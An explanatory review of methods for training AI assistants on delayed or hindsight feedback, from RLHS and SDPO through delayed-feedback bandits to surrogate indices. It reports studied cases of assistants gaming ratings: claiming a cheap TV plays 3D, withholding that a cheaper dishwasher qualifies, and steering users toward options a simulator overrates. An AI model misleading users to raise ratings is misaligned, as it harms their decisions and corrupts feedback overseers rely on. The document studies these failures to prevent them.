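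In one pair of conversations, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Two of the three sets can, and they cost $1,807 and $1,475. The third costs $953, but its listing has no information about 3D. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that all three can play 3D films and recommends the $953 set. The assistant trained with hindsight tells her that the third set's 3D capability is unspecified and recommends the $1,475 set.

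Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people recruited online. Each person got a requirement and a shopping list with hidden features. They questioned one of two versions of Llama-3-8b, both trained with DPO, by choosing from set questions with pre-generated answers. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

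| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants look the same on immediate ratings and differ only after the outcome. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but not among those who used the other. These ratings seem to be a usable measure of quality when the assistant is honest, but a poor one when it has learned to raise them.

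The two assistants also differed on tests unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44 for avoiding hallucination before the shopping training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its rate of refusing to reveal private email addresses went from 0.62 to 0.58 with immediate ratings and to 0.71 with hindsight. Gains on HaluEval, another hallucination test, were between 0.01 and 0.04. An assistant that has learned not to invent product features may well invent less elsewhere, but these are modest changes in one small model.

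### Whether the assistant can still game the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has nothing to gain by distorting the simulated outcome, even if its own world model generates that outcome. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant told the user. This holds in the shop example. The assistant can describe a 4K television as 8K, but the description is not an input to the simulator, so the customer still finds out that she has bought a 4K set.

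The assistant cannot change what the simulator believes, as argued above, but it can still steer users towards choices that the simulator already overrates. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, staying in her current job is worth 3 to the user and accepting the offer without further questions is worth 2. A simulator that thinks 80% of such firms are sound, when 60% are, values accepting at 6. Ratings based on its simulations would teach the assistant to recommend accepting. The assistant would learn this without distorting anything or knowing that the simulator is wrong, because training rewards it for recommending what the simulator overrates.

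A simulator's errors, like an overoptimistic rater's, do harm only if they vary from one option to another. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 with the weaker simulator, which is encouraging. But a weak simulator that makes scattered mistakes is a milder test than one that consistently favours some kind of choice, and Liang and colleagues don't report testing the latter.

An assistant can also withhold information without being penalized under partial hindsight, as one of the study's examples shows. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but the hindsight-trained assistant told her that only the $950 one did, and she bought it. The racks adjusted, so she had no cause for complaint. By the study's measure her utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, but a rater who learns only about the dishwasher she bought can't detect the 0.19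 shortfall. Oracle hindsight would fix this by telling her about all three dishwashers. Participants in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so their feedback would not have corrected an assistant that had talked them out of a good purchase.

The rater in step 4 also sees the conversation. If the assistant has charmed her, or persuaded her that 8K hardly matters, that can affect her rating even when the simulated outcome is accurate. Hindsight value is defined using fixed preferences $\theta$, which avoids this problem, but a real rater can only use her current judgement.

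Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt is easy in a shop because the customer's decision is one of four options. Advice about a job offer affects more than whether the user accepts. It may also lead her to negotiate a notice period, keep in touch with her old employer or spend her savings on the move, and a simulator given only "she accepted" will miss these effects. A developer could add a summary of her plans, but the assistant helped to form those plans and could affect the simulation through them. The definition also allows this influence, since $z_k$ stays inside $EU$ so that her behaviour can respond to the advice. The shopping experiments don't address the open problem of how to give the simulator her plans without including the assistant's optimism.

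### From a product fact to a year of consequences

The main weakness of the evidence is that the outcome in the shop already exists when the customer asks, so the "simulation" mostly reveals it. For outcomes that haven't happened yet, or harm that builds up slowly, the simulator has to predict what will happen in people's lives, and these experiments don't show how well a language model can do that. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for processes with several stages, and suggest simulations that adapt to the context as future work.

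The assistants were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. A more capable assistant would probably work from a better simulator, which helps, but it would also be better at finding the simulator's errors. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Using a language model as the rater is a smaller worry, because Liang and colleagues compared its judgments with people's. Thirty people judged each of ten shopping scenarios, and the model chose the same shop as the majority in all ten. Its buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are few, and the choice had a clear right answer. People may agree less with a model, and with each other, about whether a hard year in a new city was worth it. They may also blame advice for bad luck, especially if a simulator shows them only one unlucky future.

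### Learning from the user's next message

Chatbots already get a little hindsight from ordinary conversations, because users often write back to say that the code crashed, that the answer ignored their instructions or that they wanted a different tone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) trains on these messages directly, without ratings or a reward model.

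Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the model's reply and $o$ the user's next message. The model first produces $y$ from $x$ alone. The developer then puts $o$ into the prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and checks how likely the same model now finds each token of its old reply. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For the $i$-th token, the training signal is the log-ratio

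$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probability for a token and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it. If the user's message makes a token look like a mistake, its probability drops, $A_i$ is negative and training makes that token less likely next time. If the message makes the token look right, training reinforces it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it 0.06 once the complaint is in the prompt. Then $A_i = \log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and training discourages the comma along with the explanation that follows. The log-ratio addresses credit assignment within the reply by identifying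 which part caused the user's objection to the whole answer.

The same update can also be seen as training the model to imitate a teacher, which is the same model with the user's message in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It needs a model that can already interpret a complaint correctly, and the gains were less consistent in the smaller of the two Qwen models they tried.

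They trained on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection that researchers had filtered for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. As a check, they repeated the training on 14,000 unfiltered conversations. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Before | After filtered conversations | After unfiltered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (replies to general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
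| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent, even though the replies in the data came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and the method is only approximate when it learns from another model's replies. Ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates the logged replies whether or not the user liked them, cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. SDPO instead raised it to 46.1, though the model's maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

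SDPO also adapted quickly to individual preferences. With a simulated user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, Qwen3-4B beat its untrained version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted to the new preference. Unrelated messages produced log-ratios close to zero, so a change of subject did little harm.

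All of this concerns qualities that a user can judge by reading the reply. So do the benchmarks. AlpacaEval, for example, has a language model read two replies and pick the better one. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about the user and the model, the log-ratio for a whole reply equals, on average, the user's reward for it minus a normalising term. But the reward in that argument is whatever governs the user's choice of next message, so it can't include a consequence she hasn't encountered by the time she writes.

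The amount of hindsight in a follow-up therefore depends on the task. A programmer who runs the code and reports an error has seen at least the first part of the outcome that matters. The user with the job offer writes "thanks, that helps" minutes after reading the advice, so her message is still a prediction, as her thumbs-up was. If she asks the assistant to be more positive about the move, the log-ratio will penalise its warnings. Kleine Buening and colleagues caution that follow-ups may reward evasive or misleading replies, and that some users may deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. The method could also learn nothing from around 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 WildFeedback conversations, because they ended after a single reply.

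### When the user thanks the assistant for a failure

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions like these. Very small models (Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) worked for simulated users by day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. In the runs relevant here, the judge was a separate language model that read only the user's request and reaction. This method is cruder than SDPO because the model imitates whole attempts without a token-by-token signal, but both methods depend on what the user knew when she replied.

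The first problem was that an early version of the judge rewarded politeness. In a simulated online shop where users knew whether the purchase was right, one shopper asked for loafers, got nothing and thanked the assistant warmly for trying. The judge gave this message the top score. In three of the five runs with that judge, the model learned from such messages on the first night and collapsed, which in this shop meant that it almost stopped buying anything.

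A later version first checked whether the message contained a clear verdict. With it, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp leaves the cause open. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but having so few attempts to learn from doesn't obviously explain why scores fell.

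The second problem was that customers could sincerely approve of failed actions, which the judge could not detect by reading their replies more accurately. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database in which the agent makes its changes. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer thanked it and said that was everything. The judge correctly read this as sincere approval. Of the 232 conversations the judge accepted for training the larger model, only 47 had succeeded, so about 80% of the model's training examples were failures. Its success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days.

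False thanks probably don't explain the whole drop. Runs trained on the true outcome also fell, to 13%, apparently because most of their successes came from airline tasks and the model lost skill elsewhere. With three runs of each kind, the gap between this and the 4% for runs trained on customer reactions was not statistically significant. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, where runs trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on customer reactions at 2%.

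The customer whose flights were never cancelled will find out eventually, perhaps when the airline charges her for them. Kongsilp suggests that models could learn from what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because people who are polite about a failure still act on it. But by the time the customer complains, the agent will have served many others, and the developer will have to work out which conversation her complaint is about.

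## Learning from outcomes that arrive late

Once the airline charges the customer whose flights were never cancelled, the developer can rate the agent on what happened rather than on what a user expected or a simulator predicted. Training on real outcomes is difficult because the system has to keep acting while it waits for them, some will still be missing when training starts, and a single outcome may depend on dozens of actions.

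### What waiting costs

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, measure the cost of waiting as regret, the reward that the best fixed strategy would have earned minus the reward the system did earn:

$$R_n = \max_{\phi \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[ r_t\big(x_t, \phi(x_t)\big) - r_t(x_t, a_t) \Big]$$

In round $t$, $x_t$ is what the system knows about the case, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $r_t$ gives the reward. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains fixed strategies, each a rule $\phi$ for choosing an action based on $x_t$.

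In a stochastic problem, every round draws its rewards from the same distribution, and delay adds to regret. For a finite set of actions and no case-specific information,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{base}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

where $R_n^{\text{base}}$ is the regret of the same algorithm without delay, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse action $i$ is than the best action on average, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of outcomes for action $i$ that are outstanding at once. Suppose an assistant has two stock replies to a common question, one of them worse by 0.1, and never has more than 1,000 outcomes outstanding. Delay then adds at most 100 to its expected regret, whether it runs for a month or for ten years. A late outcome is as informative as a prompt one here, so the assistant loses only what it gets wrong while waiting.

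In an adversarial problem, rewards can change in any way from round to round, and delay multiplies the bound on regret. Joulani and colleagues' algorithm runs several copies of a learner. A copy that has acted does nothing more until its own outcome arrives, so no copy experiences any delay. But if up to $D$ outcomes are outstanding, the algorithm needs $D+1$ copies, and each learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If a single learner's regret is at most $f(n)$, the total is at most

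$$(D+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{D+1}\right)$$

For many learners $f(n)$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, which makes the bound $\sqrt{D+1}$ times larger. With 1,000 outcomes outstanding, the bound is about 32 times larger, and the system needs about 1,000 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. These are upper bounds, and researchers had proved the penalties unavoidable only for the case where feedback reveals the reward of every possible action, which feedback on advice does not do.

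Career advice is probably between the two cases, since the job market changes but not arbitrarily. Even the additive penalty could be large. An assistant that answers a million such questions a day and waits a year for each outcome has 365 million outcomes outstanding. The average penalty per question shrinks as the run gets longer, but that doesn't help the people who got the worse reply in the first year.

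### Learning about last year's model

Joulani and colleagues' bounds apply to an algorithm that chooses among the same actions throughout. Chatbot developers replace or retrain their models many times a year, so an outcome that arrives today results from an earlier version's reply. Suppose last year's assistant told people to accept job offers, and this year's assistant suggests that they first ask about the firm's clients. Bad outcomes from last year's advice can discourage a reply that the new model rarely gives, but they can't show whether asking about clients helps.

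The standard correction weights each old reply by the current model's probability of producing it, divided by the old model's probability. These ratios become extreme for long replies. If the current model finds each of 500 tokens 1% less likely than the old one did, the ratio is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, and the reply has almost no effect. Other replies get very large weights, so a few can dominate the result. PPO avoids this by computing a separate ratio for each token and removing the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range around its old value. This keeps training stable, but it limits how much the developer can learn from one batch before collecting new replies and, in this case, waiting another year for outcomes.

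A developer could also fit a reward model to the old replies and their outcomes, then use it to score new ones. This makes better use of old data, but the scores become less reliable as the new model's replies differ more from the old ones.

### When silence looks like success

Joulani and colleagues assume in the stochastic case that an outcome's delay doesn't depend on the outcome itself. The assumption fails if bad outcomes take longer to arrive than good ones. It also fails if people report only harm, because a user who has said nothing may be fine or may not have been harmed yet. Statisticians call such records censored, meaning observation stopped before the event had time to occur.

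Advertisers have dealt with late outcomes for years. *Display advertising* (2017) reports that a purchase (a "conversion") may follow a click on an advertisement within milliseconds or months. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) cites data that Olivier Chapelle analysed at the advertising company Criteo. In that data, only 35% of conversions came within the first hour, and about 13% came from advertisements that were more than two weeks old.

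Chapelle's 2014 model separates whether a conversion will ever happen from how long it takes. Applied to harm, let $p(x)$ be the probability that action $x$ ever causes harm, and $F(e)$ the probability that a harm, if there is one, surfaces within time $e$. Then

$$P(\text{harm reported by time } e) = p(x)\,F(e)$$

$$P(\text{silence at time } e) = \big(1 - p(x)\big) + p(x)\big(1 - F(e)\big)$$

The two terms in the second line represent the two explanations for silence, that nothing will happen or that not enough time has passed. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) also sets out these explanations. The developer fits $p(x)$ and the delay part together by choosing the values that make the observed reports and silences most likely. After fitting, the developer needs only $p(x)$ to predict harm for new actions.

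Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 pieces of advice, 5% of them cause harm, and a fifth of the harms surface within a week. After a week, 100 of the 500 harms are visible, so a developer who treats silence as success measures a harm rate of 1%. Dividing that 1% by $F(e) = 0.2$, the fraction of harms visible by then, recovers the true 5%. Of the 9,900 cases with no visible harm, 400 are harmful, or about 4%, so a week of silence is only slight evidence that the advice was good.

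Training on censored labels favours advice whose harms take longer to appear. Suppose a second kind of advice causes harm 2% of the time, and all of its harms surface within the week. Its measured rate is 2%, so training on week-old labels would favour the first kind, even though the first kind causes harm two and a half times as often. The developer would rank the two kinds correctly if their harms had the same delay.

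In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui and Fujita (2020) correct the labels by weighting the training examples. In the case above, each visible harm would count as five harms, and each silent case as about 0.96 of a success. They report that their method beat an existing one on past data and in a live test.

All these corrections depend on $F(e)$, which is hard to learn from recent data. Suppose each hidden harm has a constant daily chance of surfacing. If 5% of the advice is harmful and a fifth of the harms surface within a week, we should expect about 16 reports on the first day and 13 on the seventh. If 10% is harmful and a tenth of the harms surface within a week, we should expect about 15 and 14. The weekly total is 100 in both cases, and nobody could reliably tell them apart from one week of reports. The developer needs older cases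 whose harms have had time to surface, and has to assume that harms from new advice will take about as long to appear.

Advertising is also easier because a shop records every purchase. People harmed by advice may never report the harm or connect it with the advice. If half of all harms go unreported, even a perfect model of the delay would estimate only half the true rate, however long the developer waits.

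### One outcome after many actions

Even a complete and prompt outcome doesn't reveal which action caused it. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for language models, Zhang (2026) notes that agents often take 10 to 100 or more turns on a task. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, has the agent attempt the same task several times. It compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average and applies the result equally to every token in that attempt.

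If one mistake ruins an attempt at a 20-step task, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds about 36% of the time. In the failed attempts, any particular step was still right about 92% of the time, but GRPO penalises it anyway. Over enough attempts, the rewards from successes outweigh these penalties, because successful attempts contain only correct steps. But the signal for each step is mixed with the effects of the 19 others, and a longer task needs more attempts to separate them.

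*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further source of noise. GRPO measures every step against the average reward expected at the start of the task, even though the agent's chance of success changes along the way. After a successful search, the agent is much more likely to find the answer than it was at the start, so its next step should be measured against a higher expected reward. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward at each step. This makes training steadier, but also slower because the critic is inaccurate at first.

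#### Redistributing the reward

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, move the late reward to the steps that made it likely. They train a network on completed attempts to predict the final reward at every step, given everything so far. If $g_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, then step $t$ receives

$$r'_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

Suppose the network predicts that the user's year in the new job will score 5 out of 10. The assistant compares salaries, and the prediction stays at 5. It suggests asking about the firm's clients, and the prediction rises to 7. It recommends selling her flat, and the prediction falls to 6. The three steps receive rewards of 0, +2 and −1. If the year turns out to score 7, the method adds the remaining +1 at the end. The initial prediction of 5 plus all the rewards still equals 7.

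Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this kind of redistribution does not change the best policy, even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions can still slow learning by rewarding irrelevant steps. With perfect predictions, the agent can judge an action by its immediate redistributed reward, because no action changes the reward expected later.

One of the test tasks for RUDDER resembles advice with an early downside. The agent makes 20 moves, but only the first two matter. The right pair loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER's advantage over the other methods grew exponentially with the delay. Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to PPO raised final scores on 29 games and lowered them on 23, although it helped considerably on four games the researchers had picked for their delayed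 rewards.

Later methods divide the reward differently. Of those covered in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), the simplest gives every step an equal share, and another fits the final reward using random samples of steps.

#### Asking which actions the outcome makes more likely

Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$ with the probability $h(a \mid x, y)$ that it took $a$, given that state $y$ followed. By Bayes' rule,

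$$\frac{h(a \mid x, y)}{\pi(a \mid x)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, a)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio therefore measures how much the action raised the chance of reaching $y$. To compute the action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour, the method subtracts 1 from this ratio and multiplies the result by the reward received in $y$.

Suppose the assistant suggests asking about clients in 20% of similar conversations, but in 30% of those where the user still has a secure job a year later. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.5, so the suggestion gets credit for half the reward. A friendly greeting that appears in half of all conversations and half of the successful ones has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit. The same outcome can also update the estimated value of replies the assistant could have given but didn't.

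Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on small illustrative tasks. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning $h$ efficiently from limited data an open question. This matters here because outcomes that take a year to arrive are scarce.

#### When records cannot settle the question

Zhang proves that text records may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, career advisers might tell half their clients to accept a job offer and half to decline, based on hunches they never write down, and every client might do well. One explanation is that accepting suits everyone, and the clients who accepted would have done badly by declining. Another is that declining suits everyone, and the clients who declined would have done badly by accepting. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, so no method that uses only those records can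 distinguish them.

The problem is less serious for an assistant's own replies if it chose between them at random, given the same conversation. It is more serious for the decisions users then make, because users act on facts they never told the assistant. Zhang shows that a developer can measure an action's effect by restoring the situation just before it and trying an alternative. A developer can do this for an agent in a software sandbox, but cannot rerun a person's year in a new city.

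### What current agents use

Zhang's survey includes 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main contribution is a way of assigning credit, and 31 of them concern agents. Jiang and colleagues' Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO) adapts the hindsight idea to language. Two differently worded searches may be effectively the same action, so HPO uses an embedding model to represent each step by its meaning. It then scores steps by comparing their embeddings with those of steps from successful attempts, and adds this score to GRPO's reward for the whole attempt.

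The experiments compared HPO with PPO and GRPO on answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA, averaged over seven benchmarks) and on a text-based crafting game (TextCraft). The online version of HPO uses successful attempts from the current round of training, while the offline version uses a fixed set collected beforehand.

| Method | SearchQA, 3B model | SearchQA, 7B model | TextCraft, 3B model | TextCraft, 7B model |
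|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 76 | 89 |
| GRPO | 34.7 | 39.5 | 81 | 87 |
| HPO, online | 37.5 | 44.1 | 84 | 93 |
| HPO, offline | 39.2 | 43.9 | 86 | 93 |

The models were the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. The gain on SearchQA is about 3 to 5 points over the better of the two older methods. The SearchQA scores are averages over three runs, and GRPO's varied a lot because its reward sometimes collapsed during training. In a separate run, HPO trained the 3B model on step scores without outcome rewards, and the result was only slightly worse. A developer might therefore use a fixed set of old successes to train a model whose own outcomes are not yet known, though old successes may be a poor guide once circumstances change.

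Other methods get step-level credit from the agent itself. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) have the agent summarise its work and cite the turns that supplied important evidence. A turn gets extra credit if similar turns are cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, and an extra penalty if they are cited only in failed attempts. Qwen3-8B scored 8.5 percentage points higher with this method than with the best competing one on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, which is about seven more correct answers on a test set of only 83 questions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead mixes credit for whole attempts, which is coarse, with credit for single steps, which is noisy. The mixture depends on how low a probability the agent assigned to its own response.

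In this work, "long-horizon" means many steps, not necessarily a long time. A search agent gets feedback on whether its answer was right as soon as it finishes and can attempt the same question again, but the user with the job offer lives through the year only once. Credit assignment can make better use of her outcome, but methods that compare repeated attempts would need someone to simulate the alternatives.

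### Questions that have already resolved

Forecasting avoids most of these difficulties. A developer can take a question such as "Will this company file for bankruptcy by 30 June?" after the date has passed, show a model only material from before the deadline, and ask for a probability $p$. The answer $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A common penalty is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

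$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for certainty. The model therefore does best on average by giving its honest estimate, although any single outcome is partly luck.

This works so well because a forecast usually has no effect on the event. The bankruptcy would have happened whatever the model predicted, so one outcome can score every possible forecast, including those of a model that didn't exist at the time. Joulani and colleagues call this full information, whereas with advice we see only the result of the action someone took. It also helps that the developer can train on years of past questions at once, that each question comes with a date and a rule for settling it, and that there is only one forecast to credit.

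The labels are reliable only if the developer selects the questions carefully. The answer may already be in the model's original training data, or in an article that someone updated after the question's date. Selecting questions because they have already resolved can also reintroduce censoring. A question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve to yes as soon as the event happens, but to no only in 2030. If a developer collected every such question that had resolved by 2026, all the answers would be yes, and the model would learn to expect dramatic events. Selecting questions by their deadline avoids this.

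A good forecaster could help the user by estimating the chance that the small firm fails. But her choice affects how her year goes, so training on resolved questions doesn't directly teach a model which choice to recommend.

### Mixing many early labels with a few late ones

A developer of an advice model may have many immediate ratings but few late outcomes. Pooling them would let the immediate ratings dominate, while using only the late outcomes would waste most of the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that could combine them, although it was developed for unreliable feedback in general. Each training prompt describes how the response will be evaluated. When the model is deployed, the prompt describes a better evaluator, and the developer hopes that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

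When outcomes arrive late, the developer could label most examples "rated straight after the conversation" and a few "rated a year later". The model could use all the examples to learn what good advice has in common, and use the labels to learn how the two standards differ. The developer would then always include "rated a year later" in the prompt when users talk to the model.

Harris and colleagues' two experiments don't test this use. In the first, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted writing, with labels naming the slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing, a label that never appeared in training. An automated grader judged 64.8% of paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

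In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B checked one-digit additions. It earned 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and $s$ for accepting one. The label indicated the value of $s$, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When the label described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs; the method worked in six and failed in three.

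Neither experiment varied when the rating took place. The second mixed better and worse feedback in equal parts, since honesty scored higher in half the examples where the user's answer was wrong, those with $s$ below 1. Late outcomes, by contrast, might be one example in a thousand. The model could also work out whether a sum was right, so the label only had to prompt it to use that knowledge. The label "rated a year later" can't supply knowledge of what will happen during that year, and a few late outcomes may not be enough for the model to learn it.

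Late labels would have one advantage over the labels in the experiments. Harris and colleagues worry that a model may not take a description of an ideal evaluator seriously if no such evaluator ever gave a rating. Ratings collected a year later would actually be in the training data. But they would be ratings of last year's replies, given by the users who bothered to answer, and the model might learn to associate the label with features of those replies and users as well as with better advice.

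## Using early measurements to stand in for late outcomes

A developer who has late outcomes for some past users can learn which early measurements predict those outcomes. The developer can then score new actions by these early measurements, called surrogates, without waiting. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and a developer of career advice might use users' job satisfaction after six weeks.

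### Building a surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They start from records of past cases, which contain each person's background $X$, early measurements $S$ and late outcome $Y$. The index is the average late outcome of past people with the same background and early measurements:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{past}}[\,Y \mid S = s, X = x\,]$$

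They then take an experiment in which some people get a new action ($W = 1$) and others don't ($W = 0$). As soon as the early measurements are in, they compare the two groups' average index. With random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,\mu(S, X) \mid W = 0\,]$$

Suppose that in past data, each extra point of satisfaction at six weeks was associated with 3 more points on a score for the whole year, and each extra month of savings was associated with 2 more points. New advice raises satisfaction by half a point but lowers savings by one month. The index, which predicts the full-year score, changes by $0.5 \times 3 - 1 \times 2 = -0.5$, so the developer would reject advice that looks good on satisfaction alone.

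Besides random assignment, the estimate relies on two assumptions:

- Surrogacy: among people with the same background and early measurements, knowing who got the new action tells us nothing more about the late outcome. The action must affect the outcome only through the surrogates, and no unmeasured cause may influence both the surrogates and the outcome.
- Comparability: people with the same background and early measurements have the same late outcomes in the new experiment as in the past data.

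The developer cannot test either assumption at the time, because the late outcomes of the people in the experiment are still missing.

### Nine years of job training from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the late outcomes were already known. GAIN was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside county, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years (36 quarters). The programme raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

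The researchers hid Riverside's late outcomes and built the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They used early employment, earnings and welfare receipt as surrogates. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
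| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate was far too high for years because the programme's large early gains faded. The index did better because it used data from the other places to estimate how strongly early employment predicts employment years later. With six quarters of data, the index also put the effect on earnings at $239 a quarter, close to the true effect of $249. The naive estimate was $327.

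This is a good result, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The index gave 1.1 points after one quarter and 6.1 after six, and someone using it at the time would not have known when to trust it. The nine years of records from the other three places also covered the same period as Riverside's. A forecaster in 1990 would have had to learn the relation from people who looked for work about a decade earlier.

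Restoring the hidden outcomes let Athey and colleagues check the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable after six quarters, when the programme predicted only 0.4 points of employment beyond what the surrogates explained. Comparability failed the statistical test, though the gap was only about 1.1 points. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they could not show that the programme helped.

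### How a surrogate can get the sign wrong

Suppose the developer of the career assistant measures satisfaction at six weeks but not savings. In the past data, 80% of satisfied users were doing well a year later, compared with 40% of dissatisfied ones. The current advice leaves half of users satisfied, so 60% end up doing well.

A new version encourages people to rent a nicer flat near the office, and 70% are satisfied at six weeks. The index predicts that $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 40 = 68\%$ will do well. But the rent uses up their savings, so they have none to rely on if the job goes wrong. The share doing well falls by 15 points in both groups, to 65% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users. The true figure is $0.7 \times 65 + 0.3 \times 25 = 53\%$, which is a loss of 7 points rather than the gain of 8 that the developer expected.

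Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. An action raises the surrogate, and a higher surrogate goes with better outcomes, but the action still makes outcomes worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that rule it out. A higher surrogate must go with outcomes that are at least as good, the action must not make high surrogate values less common, and people at the same surrogate level must do no worse with the action than without it. The advice about flats breaks only the last condition, because satisfied users do worse with it than satisfied users did before. The developer can learn this only by collecting late outcomes for the new advice, and the surrogate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

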